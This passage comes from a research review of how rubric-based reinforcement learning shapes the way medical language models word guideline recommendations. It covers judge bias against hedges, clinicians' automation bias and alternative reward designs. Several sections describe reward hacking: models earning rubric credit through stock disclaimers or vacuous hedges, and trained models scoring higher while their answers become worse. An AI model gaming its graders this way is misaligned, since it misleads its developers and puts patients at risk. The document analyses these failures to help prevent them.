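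| Where to place the mesh in open repair? | No preferred position | Suggests a position behind the muscle |
| Collagen mesh laid on top of the muscle? | No recommendation for or against | Strong recommendation against one type |

The strong recommendation relied on a long-term series of patients in which many hernias came back. GPT-5.1 also tended to rate the evidence on diagnosis as "low" where the panel had often rated it "very low". But it did not always make a recommendation where the panel had made none. For example, neither recommended a particular route for creating the stoma.

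Śmietański and colleagues attribute the differences to the model's lower threshold for acting on weak evidence. That threshold may be defensible, because GRADE allows weak recommendations when certainty is low, and a surgeon may find a cautious suggestion more useful than no recommendation. Most of the model's additions were also suitably labelled as tentative. The strong recommendation against collagen mesh is harder to defend. The comparison covers one session with one model, which was given the European guideline, so the agreement may partly reflect copying.

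### Models that are too cautious

In eye surgery, the errors went the other way. *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V4 three times on each of 38 recommendations about a laser operation for short sight. It compared the models' ratings with the guideline's on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). Agreement was good for GPT-5.5 Instant (0.884, where 1 is perfect) and moderate for DeepSeek-V4 (0.739). Every mismatch was towards a weaker endorsement than the guideline's. For example, DeepSeek-V4 gave −1 to a statement that the guideline rated +1, because it rejected a technical definition.

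This result is compatible with the endoscopy study because the tasks differ. Rating a recommendation requires a model to assess its strength, much as the second prompt required of GPT-5.2. A doctor's question about what to do doesn't require this. The models in the eye study are also newer, and a model can only misrate a top-rated recommendation by rating it too low.

*Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5*, a study of spinal fractures, also found restraint. Both models showed more awareness of their limits on questions where the guideline had found insufficient evidence than on questions with a graded recommendation. In heart disease, *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports a problem with accuracy. GPT-4o-mini made 158 errors on American guideline recommendations, and 115 of them concerned the weakest class of positive recommendation.

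Models therefore don't always state advice more firmly than the guideline does. The clearest evidence that they sometimes do comes from ordinary questions about weak recommendations, where a biased recommendation would also be easiest to miss.

### How a rubric could reward firmer wording

In the drug A rubric, a tentative recommendation can earn the same 5 points as an unqualified instruction. The rubric therefore doesn't reward a model for becoming firmer, or for becoming less firm if it starts out too firm.

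Training pushes a model towards firmer wording if the judge sometimes fails to count a tentative recommendation. Suppose the judge passes every answer with "should" but only 90% of those with "consider". Answers with "should" then earn 0.025 more reward on average, a tenth of the 0.25 at stake. If the base model uses each wording half the time, the formula for the ideal trained model predicts "should" in 56% of answers at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.01. These pass rates are invented, but they show how a small, consistent error by the judge can change a model's tone under a weak KL penalty.

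Longer rubrics may put only slight pressure on models to state advice firmly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how an ordinary rubric reward changed. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. Softening the recommendation should lower the reward even less. After training, the model's central advice was sometimes harder to find. In one answer, the instruction to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. Such an answer may earn more points while giving its main recommendation less authority.

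### Do judges mark down hedged answers?

Some judges do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to factual answers that people had already marked right or wrong. Five language models then graded the answers against a reference answer, much as a rubric judge does. The table shows how often each model accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

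| Judge | Plain answer | Confident phrase added | Hedge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Hedging barely affected human graders, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. GPT-4-turbo showed no penalty on this task either, so a developer could avoid much of the problem by choosing the judge carefully. The penalty also depends on the task. When Llama-3-70B had to pick the better of two answers without a reference, adding hedges to the stronger model's answers cut their share of wins from 58.6% to 22.8%.

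The reward models used in RLHF show a similar bias. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters whose preferences train such models also disfavoured hedges. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave the same answer a higher reward when a higher confidence score was attached, even when it was the worse of two answers.

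Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer began with a hedge. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations reduced the bias substantially, which suggests that developers can correct it if they check for it.

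In most of these tests, plain statements did at least as well as emphatic ones. Training against such judges would therefore favour "take drug A" over "definitely take drug A", but even the plain instruction is too firm for a weak recommendation.

But all of these experiments concern doubt about whether an answer is correct. "I'm not sure, but the answer is drug A" expresses that doubt, whereas "drug A is a reasonable option" can accurately report a weak recommendation. A judge might penalise the first and accept the second. Finding out would require testing judges on the wording guideline panels use, such as "we suggest" and "consider".

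Some developers penalise hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each uncertain phrase beyond an allowance that grows with the length of the description. Five excess phrases cut the reward to 61% of its original value. The aim is reasonable, because a model can avoid being marked wrong by calling everything "hard to tell". A similar rule in medicine would need to exempt the tentative wording of weak recommendations.

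### Can the judge enforce a qualifier?

A criterion could require the qualifier, for example by asking that the answer recommend drug A as a conditional option, but judges do not reliably enforce such requirements. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 16.6% of these cases, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. A judge could likewise pass an answer that says "take drug A" without saying that the recommendation is conditional.

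A stronger judge helped. In medicine, the stronger models rejected 39% to 65% of the criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 15% to 21% of those newly credited by GPT-OSS-120B. But even a better judge can't apply a requirement that isn't in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% covered errors and things to avoid. They point out that it is much easier for rubric writers to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it might be misleading or overconfident.

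In the study's medical run with the stronger judge, a panel of models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct and less relevant. They contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the study did not measure how firmly the answers were worded.

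### What links inflation to training

No study found for this topic links rubric training to models stating advice more firmly than guidelines do. OpenAI has not disclosed the rewards used to train GPT-5.2's medical answers, so the endoscopy results may reflect rubrics, human preferences, the model's training text or a general tendency to write directly.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models that had been through RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while base models and models trained only to follow instructions used more hedges. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewards favouring overconfidence tended to produce models that overstated their confidence, and rewards favouring underconfidence tended to produce models that understated it. Neither study used rubrics, but the Open Rubric System's developers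 described their trained model as readier to take a stance instead of hedging.

A direct test looks feasible. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that lets researchers give a judge a chosen bias and observe how training exploits it. Researchers could train a model on a medical rubric using a judge that misses tentatively worded recommendations, then have people who don't know the judge's grades rate how firm the model's answers are before and after training.

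### Do clinicians follow incorrect AI advice?

Clinicians often act on wrong advice from a computer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

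| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The system was simulated, and almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, so the figures should not be used to predict error rates in a clinic.

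The effect extends beyond mammograms. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made diagnoses much less accurate than no advice did. They add that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that explaining a wrong recommendation can sometimes increase trust in it. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found that physicians using a language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with trainee radiologists, found that more training gave strong protection.

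Clinicians do not always defer to the model, though. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access must often have passed over answers that would have helped them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real clinics and found no detectable change in physicians' notes, including their treatment plans. That trial did not give physicians wrong advice, and comparing notes in general could miss a switch from one drug to a similar one.

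How much doctors defer to a tool probably depends on how it presents its advice and how hard that advice is to check. A suggested mammogram category appears beside the image and takes effort to refute, whereas a doctor using a chatbot has to ask for its opinion and can ignore it. A recommendation for drug A may be closer to the mammogram case, because a doctor who looks it up will find the same advice in the guideline.

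### Does confident wording increase deference?

Firmer wording could lead doctors to defer more to a model's advice, but the evidence is limited. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Some trainee family doctors interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* named plausible-sounding answers as a possible source of bias, and three recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. Such interviews can show that doctors recognise the problem, but they can't measure how large it is. Tayebi Arasteh cites research in which models' explanations left readers more confident than the models' own internal estimates warranted.

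All of the experiments on incorrect advice described here tested health professionals. Patients know less, so they are less able to challenge a recommendation. Non-specialists were also more susceptible to incorrect advice, which suggests that patients would defer more, but that is an extrapolation. An experiment could test this by giving patients and clinicians the same mistaken recommendation, worded with either "consider" or "should", and comparing how many followed it.

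Certainty inflation could matter even if confident wording is not itself persuasive. Doctors can be more cautious about weak recommendations, as the Dutch family doctors seem to have been, only if they know which ones are weak. GPT-5.2's answers usually did not indicate this.

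## Would rewarding expressions of uncertainty help?

A developer whose model states weak recommendations too firmly could add a criterion that rewards expressing uncertainty. GPT-5.2 worded its endoscopy advice much better when Maida and colleagues prompted it to, so at least one model already has the skill this would reinforce. But better wording does not guarantee more varied treatment, because a model can add a caveat to every answer and still recommend drug A every time.

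### Three kinds of hedge

Hedges differ in how much they tell the reader about the choice.

| Kind of hedge | Example | Sample criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Generic caveat | "Consult your doctor before starting treatment." | Advises the user to speak to a health professional |
| Calibrated statement | "The evidence for drug A over drug B is weak." | States that the recommendation is weak and rests on low-certainty evidence |
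| Decision-changing hedge | "Drug A or drug B is reasonable, depending on weight and cost." | Presents both drugs as reasonable, explains how weight and cost affect the choice, and follows any such facts the user has given |

A generic caveat fits any medical question, so it contains no information about the two drugs. A calibrated statement is more useful because a doctor who reads it may reconsider the choice. But it doesn't specify when drug B would be better, and a model can add it to "take drug A" without changing the rest of the answer. A decision-changing hedge includes the conditions that would change the recommendation, so a patient who has to pay for the drug can decide differently from one who doesn't. It is also the closest of the three to what GRADE expects of a clinician when a recommendation is weak.

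Rubrics already reward generic caveats. Criteria for safety disclaimers carry 8.4% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed and 18.6% in HealthBench.

HealthBench also has criteria for hedging itself, and physicians apply them fairly consistently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 19.2% of cases about hedging, the lowest rate among seven themes. The highest was 30.0%, for seeking missing context. A language model may be a slightly worse judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.61 for agreement with physicians on the nine hedging criteria, compared with 0.66 for the average physician.

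Many hedging criteria concern missing facts about the patient rather than weak evidence. Lyu and colleagues' principles distinguish questions that contain enough information, questions where the model could ask for more, and questions that only an examination or test can settle. Weak evidence for drug A over drug B fits none of these categories, because the doubt would remain after the patient had answered every question and taken every test. A developer who wants models to disclose weak evidence has to write a criterion about the evidence.

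### The effect on the choice of drug

Suppose the developer adds 5 points for a calibrated statement to the drug A rubric, raising the total from 20 to 25, and answers meet this criterion equally often whichever drug they recommend. An answer that meets every other criterion earns 25/25 if it recommends drug A and 20/25 if it recommends drug B. The reward gap falls from 0.25 to 0.20. With a base share of 60% and β = 0.1, the share of answers recommending drug A falls only from 94.8% to 91.7%.

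Five points for plain language would produce the same small reduction as points for uncertainty, since any criterion that both drugs meet equally makes the drug A criterion a smaller part of the total. To bring the share down to 75%, the developer would need to add about 52 points of such criteria to the original 20.

Under the usual form of GRPO, the reduction disappears once every sampled answer contains the hedge. In the earlier sample of 10 answers with drug A and 6 with drug B, the rewards would be 1.00 and 0.80. GRPO rescales these to +0.77 and −1.29, the same scores as without the hedging criterion. The criterion has some effect early in training, while only some answers hedge. If half of the answers for each drug hedge and all meet the other criteria, the gap between the two drugs' average rescaled scores is 1.44 instead of 2.07. It returns to 2.07 as the model learns to hedge every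 time.

Answers that recommend drug B might hedge more often, which would raise their scores. Suppose that at first 80% of them hedge, compared with only 40% of answers that recommend drug A. The ideal model at β = 0.1 then recommends drug A 87% of the time. At β = 0.05, the share returns to about 98%, because the best-scoring answers both recommend drug A and hedge.

Rewarding hedges can help more when the hedge changes the recommendation, at least for patients who mention a relevant fact. Suppose drug B is cheaper and the patient says that cost matters. An answer that therefore recommends drug B earns the 5 hedging points but loses the 5 for drug A. An answer that recommends drug A regardless does the reverse. Both score 20/25, so drug A stays at its base share of 60%. If the hedging criterion is worth 8 points, drug A's share falls to 34%.

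If a patient mentions neither weight nor cost, an answer can earn full marks by recommending drug A first and listing the conditions that favour drug B. The model's first choice would then be as uniform as before, but the patient would at least know when to question it. Changing the first choice would require rewriting the drug A criterion, for example to accept either drug.

### How models can game a hedging criterion

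Rubric training can improve how models handle uncertainty. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical dialogues, using rubrics that a language model wrote with HealthBench criteria as examples. On the hard part of HealthBench, which they excluded from those examples, the model's hedging score rose from 12.2 to 32.2 after training on about 2,000 dialogues and to 43.8 after about 28,000. This score covers every criterion for conversations about uncertainty, so part of the gain may come from more complete answers. Communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1, which Wang and colleagues attribute to safety constraints in the rubrics.

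A stock disclaimer is the easiest hedge for a model to learn. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training, the share of disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. The share rose only 2.9 percentage points for criteria that required the judge to verify facts. The extra disclaimers didn't raise safety ratings from judges who hadn't seen the rubric. These judges gave the trained model 5.61 out of 7, slightly below the untrained model's 5.76.

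Models can also earn points for a hedge they never make. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where a judge passes a criterion even though the answer lacks the required content. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

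To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a criterion required but keep the generic statements. The judges detected the missing content only some of the time. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the criteria it had passed before, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

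Hedging criteria seem especially likely to reward vague answers, since "every treatment has pros and cons" sounds much like a statement about weak evidence. If the deletion results applied to the 5-point hedging criterion, an answer that described the evidence would earn on average only 0.036 more than a vague one with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and 0.060 more with GPT-5.4-mini, instead of the intended 0.20. Fan and Yoon did not report separate results for hedging, but they list "defensive qualifications" among the statements that earn credit without the required content.

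The proposed remedy has the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score is used. The method also rewrites vague criteria during training, so that "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 13.02 for accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench, versus 10.56 with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22. Each setting had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

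A developer can apply the same idea when writing a criterion that rewards hedging. A model can meet "acknowledges uncertainty" with a stock phrase, whereas "states that the evidence for drug A over drug B is of low certainty" gives the judge a specific claim to look for.

### Higher scores, worse answers

A hedge that earns points separately from the recommendation can also offset the points lost for a bad recommendation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not test hedging criteria, but it examined this kind of compensation. The researchers trained two small models on medical rubrics for 300 GRPO steps without a KL penalty. They measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, and appropriateness with separate physician-written criteria that they held out from training. The appropriateness criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for the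 user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that message.

The researchers blame the weighted sum, which lets a model that misses the main decision recover the lost points by mentioning many easy items. In edits to the untrained model's answers, naming one more checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100.

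Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the reward, with results averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
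| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added for relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Grouped criteria in their original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Full ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping accounts for most of the recovery to 36.8. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Even the full method left the model well below its score before training. A KL penalty of 0.04 kept appropriateness at 49.3 under the weighted sum, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little. A language model assigned all of these scores, and a judge model from another company ranked the models in nearly the same order.

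The added relevance criterion is the closest comparison for a hedging criterion. It required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and it increased the rubric's total weight by 20% to 50%. Five points for hedging would increase the drug A rubric's total weight by 25%. The result shows that one extra criterion can noticeably change a model's answers. But the relevance criterion described almost exactly what the held-out criteria measured, so it was unusually likely to raise the held-out score.

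Grouping criteria could stop a model from omitting the hedge, but a careless grouping would make the choice of drug more uniform. Suppose a developer combines "recommends drug A first" and the calibrated statement into one group worth 10 points, earned only by meeting both. An unqualified recommendation of drug A would then earn none of the 10 points, but nor would a well-hedged recommendation of drug B, which would score 15/25. The gap between hedged answers for the two drugs would grow to 0.40, and if every answer hedges, the share recommending drug A at β = 0.1 would rise to 98.8%. Grouping the hedge with a criterion that both drugs can meet, such as explaining side effects, would avoid this.

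### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can have the model state its confidence as a number and score that number, instead of rewarding particular phrases. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence and 0.30 if it states 100%, so training on this penalty favors accurate statements of confidence.

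Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to worsen a model's calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, and its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, well above its accuracy. An earlier method, RLCR, adds a Brier penalty to the reward. It improved calibration in their comparison, but its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. Ma and colleagues explain that when a model is overconfident, updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

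The paper's own method avoids the conflict by having the model write its answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness updates only the answer, and the reward for calibration updates only the confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 in the untrained model to 0.128, and accuracy was about the same as GRPO's. The method also worked on programming tasks.

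In medicine, researchers have mostly tried such training on questions about images. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) uses a Brier-based loss to improve stated confidence and leaves open-ended questions to future work. *CARE* (2026) includes short open-ended questions. On one set, training the model to imitate worked examples raised its score from 0.513 to 0.803, and further training with a calibration reward raised it to 0.881.

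These methods need a reference answer to judge whether the model was right. A question about what a scan shows usually has one, but the choice between drug A and drug B under a weak recommendation does not. Ma and colleagues' target for confidence depends partly on the share of sampled answers that are correct. If the guideline were the answer key and 95% of sampled answers recommended drug A, as the guideline does, the target for those answers would be at least 95%. The model would then learn to express near certainty about a recommendation that the panel called weak.

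Even a good target would mainly change how confident the model sounds. Ma and colleagues keep the calibration reward from influencing the answer, and *Just how sure are you?* adds a KL term to preserve the model's distribution of answers. Both choices protect accuracy, but they also mean that a model that recommends drug A too often would keep doing so, though its stated confidence would be more accurate.

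### The cost of hedging too much

Vague advice does harm when the evidence is strong. After the TREAT trial, an answer that called a haemoglobin target of 13 g/dL a matter of preference would have hidden the increased risk of stroke. A criterion that rewards hedging on every question would encourage such answers. About three-quarters of the endoscopy statements that Maida and colleagues tested were strong recommendations, so requiring every answer to sound tentative would be wrong for most of them.

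An answer can also be right to admit that the evidence is uncertain while recommending an action firmly. The earlier patient on warfarin with a bleed inside the skull needs treatment now, and an answer should say so plainly, even if it truthfully mentions that the evidence for treatment is poor. A criterion for such a case should reward an answer that gives a direct instruction and puts any remark about the evidence after it.

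Rubric developers already recognise both kinds of error. Gunjal and colleagues prompted a language model to write deliberately worse answers, and suggested both removing medical disclaimers and replacing step-by-step instructions with vague advice. In one criterion for the feverish baby, the physicians warn against an emergency referral that is "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect".

A developer could therefore reward a hedge only on questions that warrant one, and deduct points for an unwarranted one. *ConRub-Med* (2026) tested a broader version of this deduction, using a rubric that subtracts points for incorrect content instead of treating it the same as missing content. Models trained with ordinary pass-or-fail scoring earned higher training rewards (0.780 to 0.802, compared with 0.751 to 0.753), but averaged lower on medical tests in a matched comparison (49.26, compared with 51.51).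 The deductions make it riskier for a model to add unsupported statements that might earn points. Applied to hedging, they would lower a model's score for calling strong evidence weak, but the rubric writer would first need to know which recommendations are weak.

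## Would tying rewards to evidence grades help?

Many guidelines label their weak recommendations, so a developer could use those labels when designing the reward. In the drug A example, the panel's recommendation was weak and based on low-certainty evidence, but the rubric left out both facts. A developer who included them could give the drug A criterion fewer points, require the answer to state the grade, or accept either drug.

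No published study seems to have trained a model in any of these ways and then measured its treatment choices. The shares in the table come from the formula for the ideal trained model, with a base share of 60%. This calculation assumes that answers meet every other criterion and state the evidence grade when the rubric asks for it.

| Criterion about the treatment | Reward, drug A | Reward, drug B | Share recommending drug A at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.01 |
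|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends drug A first (5 points) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 94.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Recommends drug A first (1 point) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 74% | 99.9% |
| Recommends drug A first and states the grade (5 points) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 94.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Recommends either drug (5 points) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |

### Linking criteria to evidence

All of these designs need a rubric that records where each criterion came from. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench relies on expert opinion and so risks building regional biases and individual doctors' habits into models. Their roadmap would tie each criterion to a particular version of a guideline, weight it by its GRADE rating, let the patient's context override it, and feed patients' later outcomes back into the reward. However, a guideline panel's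 error would then affect every criterion derived from its guideline, whereas one doctor's habit affects only the few criteria that doctor writes.

Parts of the proposal already exist in benchmarks. *GAPS* (2025) uses a GRADE-based process to generate rubrics from guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) draws on about 40,000 documents and stores the certainty of evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields. It also records each document's issuing organisation and version, so its developers can find every criterion that a guideline revision affects. A developer with such a record in April 2007 could have found all the criteria that still used the old haemoglobin target, but models trained on them would have needed retraining.

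A link to a guideline does not show how strong its advice is. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, checked the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. A language model found a supporting guideline passage for 881 of the 985 clinical criteria. Only nine concerned a point on which the guideline noted a lack of consensus or evidence. The 881 would include any criteria based on weak recommendations as well as those based on strong ones.

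### Giving weak recommendations fewer points

If the developer cuts the drug A criterion from 5 points to 1, the rubric's total falls from 20 to 16 and the reward gap falls from 0.25 to 1/16, or 0.0625. At β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of drug A by 1.87 instead of 12.2, and the share of responses recommending it rises from 60% to 74% instead of 94.8%. The 74% is close to the 75% that the panel in the earlier example expected, but this is a coincidence.

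This protection weakens quickly as the KL penalty shrinks. The share is 84% at β = 0.05 and 99.9% at β = 0.01. To keep it at 74% with β = 0.01, the developer would have to cut the criterion's weight to about a tenth of a point. Several published training runs used a β below 0.01 or no effective penalty. Without a penalty, a lower weight only delays the rise to 100%.

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which can remove the protection even sooner. Once every sampled answer meets the other criteria, this division gives a 1-point criterion the same influence as a 5-point one. A developer who wants to weight criteria by grade would therefore need both a fairly strong KL penalty and a version of GRPO without the division.

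### Requiring the answer to state the grade

The developer could instead rewrite the criterion as "recommends drug A first and states that this is a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence", still worth 5 points. This criterion is easier to judge than a general request for hedging because the judge can compare the stated grade with the stored one. Readers who see the grade also know to treat the recommendation with caution.

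The choice of drug still affects the reward. Suppose that at first only 10% of the answers recommending drug A include the grade. At β = 0.1, the ideal model states the grade in 44% of all its answers and recommends drug A in 76%. At β = 0.05, the figures are 90% and 96%, so the model learns to describe the recommendation accurately but also to make it nearly every time. A separate criterion for stating the grade, which answers recommending drug B could also meet, would reduce the gap only as much as the hedging criterion did.

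*FaithMed*, a method for training models to use evidence, has a similar limitation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on its 15 yes-or-no criteria for a model's reasoning as it searches the medical literature. The criteria cover how the model poses the question, finds evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and assesses the conclusion. Some reward the model for pointing out that sources disagree, admitting that the evidence is weak or naming a trade-off between treatments. None requires a formal evidence grade or addresses who paid the panel.

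The method scores each reasoning step against the relevant criteria and adds a small bonus to the usual reward for a correct final answer. Across seven medical benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 47.8%, compared with 41.0% when the reward covered only the final answer. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.2%, compared with 56.5%. Rewarding careful use of evidence thus improved accuracy, at least on questions with a right answer.

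The larger model improved less on the criteria closest to this problem, which cover uncertainty, trade-offs and checking for premature conclusions. Its score on them rose from 9.0 to 19.1 out of 100. Another criterion rewards the model for relying on the most direct or authoritative source, and one of its examples ranks a public agency's guideline above a background article. That is sensible in general, but it could increase the influence of a biased guideline. The main reward also still depends on the correct final answer, so the model could describe the case for drug B well and lose that reward for recommending it.

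Rewarding faithfulness to evidence too heavily can also make a model hedge. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) varied the weight of a reward for staying faithful to the evidence. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 increased the faithfulness score from 58.7 to 82.6 and accuracy from 74.56% to 75.12%. At a weight of 1.0, faithfulness reached 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.05% and the model began to hedge. The accuracy differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

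### Accepting more than one treatment

For a weak recommendation, the developer could replace the criterion "recommends drug A first" with "recommends drug A or drug B". Complete answers then earn 20 out of 20 with either drug, so the ideal model keeps the base model's 60–40 split at any β above zero. If the base model already recommends drug A too often, the new criterion neither corrects that bias nor adds to it.

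Someone also has to list the acceptable treatments. If the developer takes the list from the guideline, a panel with ties to a drug company can leave out a competitor's drug. If the list is too long, the model loses no points for recommending a poor treatment.

Bhatt and Zitnik's method, GUIDER, uses a reward that allows for more than one line of reasoning. In one of their examples, a British and a Brazilian guideline reach the same advice about a blood test for heart damage through different steps. A reward based on one guideline's steps would penalise a model for following the other's. GUIDER therefore generates several plausible reasoning paths for each patient, scores them by how well they cover the steps in an annotated guideline path, and rewards the model for agreeing with the better ones.

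The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model on MedGUIDE, a benchmark of cancer-treatment decisions.

| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitation, then GRPO, on answers only | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitation, then GRPO, on answers and one reference path | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Training on a single path made the model's reasoning follow the guideline more closely but its answers less accurate. GUIDER improved both, so allowing several paths need not lower quality. But GUIDER gives reasoning its full reward if the final answer matches the target and no reward if it does not. In the drug A example, a model could earn credit for several different justifications for drug A, but none for recommending drug B, however sound its reasoning. Bhatt and Zitnik trained with β = 0.04. The formula predicts that almost every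 answer would recommend drug A at that value.

A developer could adapt the method by replacing the single target with a set of acceptable treatments. Bhatt and Zitnik did not test this.

### Collapse when rewards are equal

A zero reward gap is no guarantee that a model will keep recommending both drugs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that training can favour one of two equally rewarded outcomes simply because the model already produces it more often. In the paper's simplified model, the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes *i* and *j* changes according to

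$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* is its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes both earn more than the average, the more common one gets the larger push. The paper concludes that collapse is unavoidable.

The equation supports a narrower conclusion. If every answer earns the same reward, each *a* is zero and nothing changes. The drift requires some worse answers that pull the average down. Suppose the base model recommends drug A in 48% of its answers, drug B in 32% and an unsuitable drug in the other 20%. The rubric accepts A and B equally and rejects the unsuitable drug. Solving the equation for this case shows how drug A gains on drug B as the model learns to avoid the unsuitable drug:

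| Answers with the unsuitable drug | Drug A's share of the acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 60% |
| 2% | 71% |
| 0.2% | 84% |

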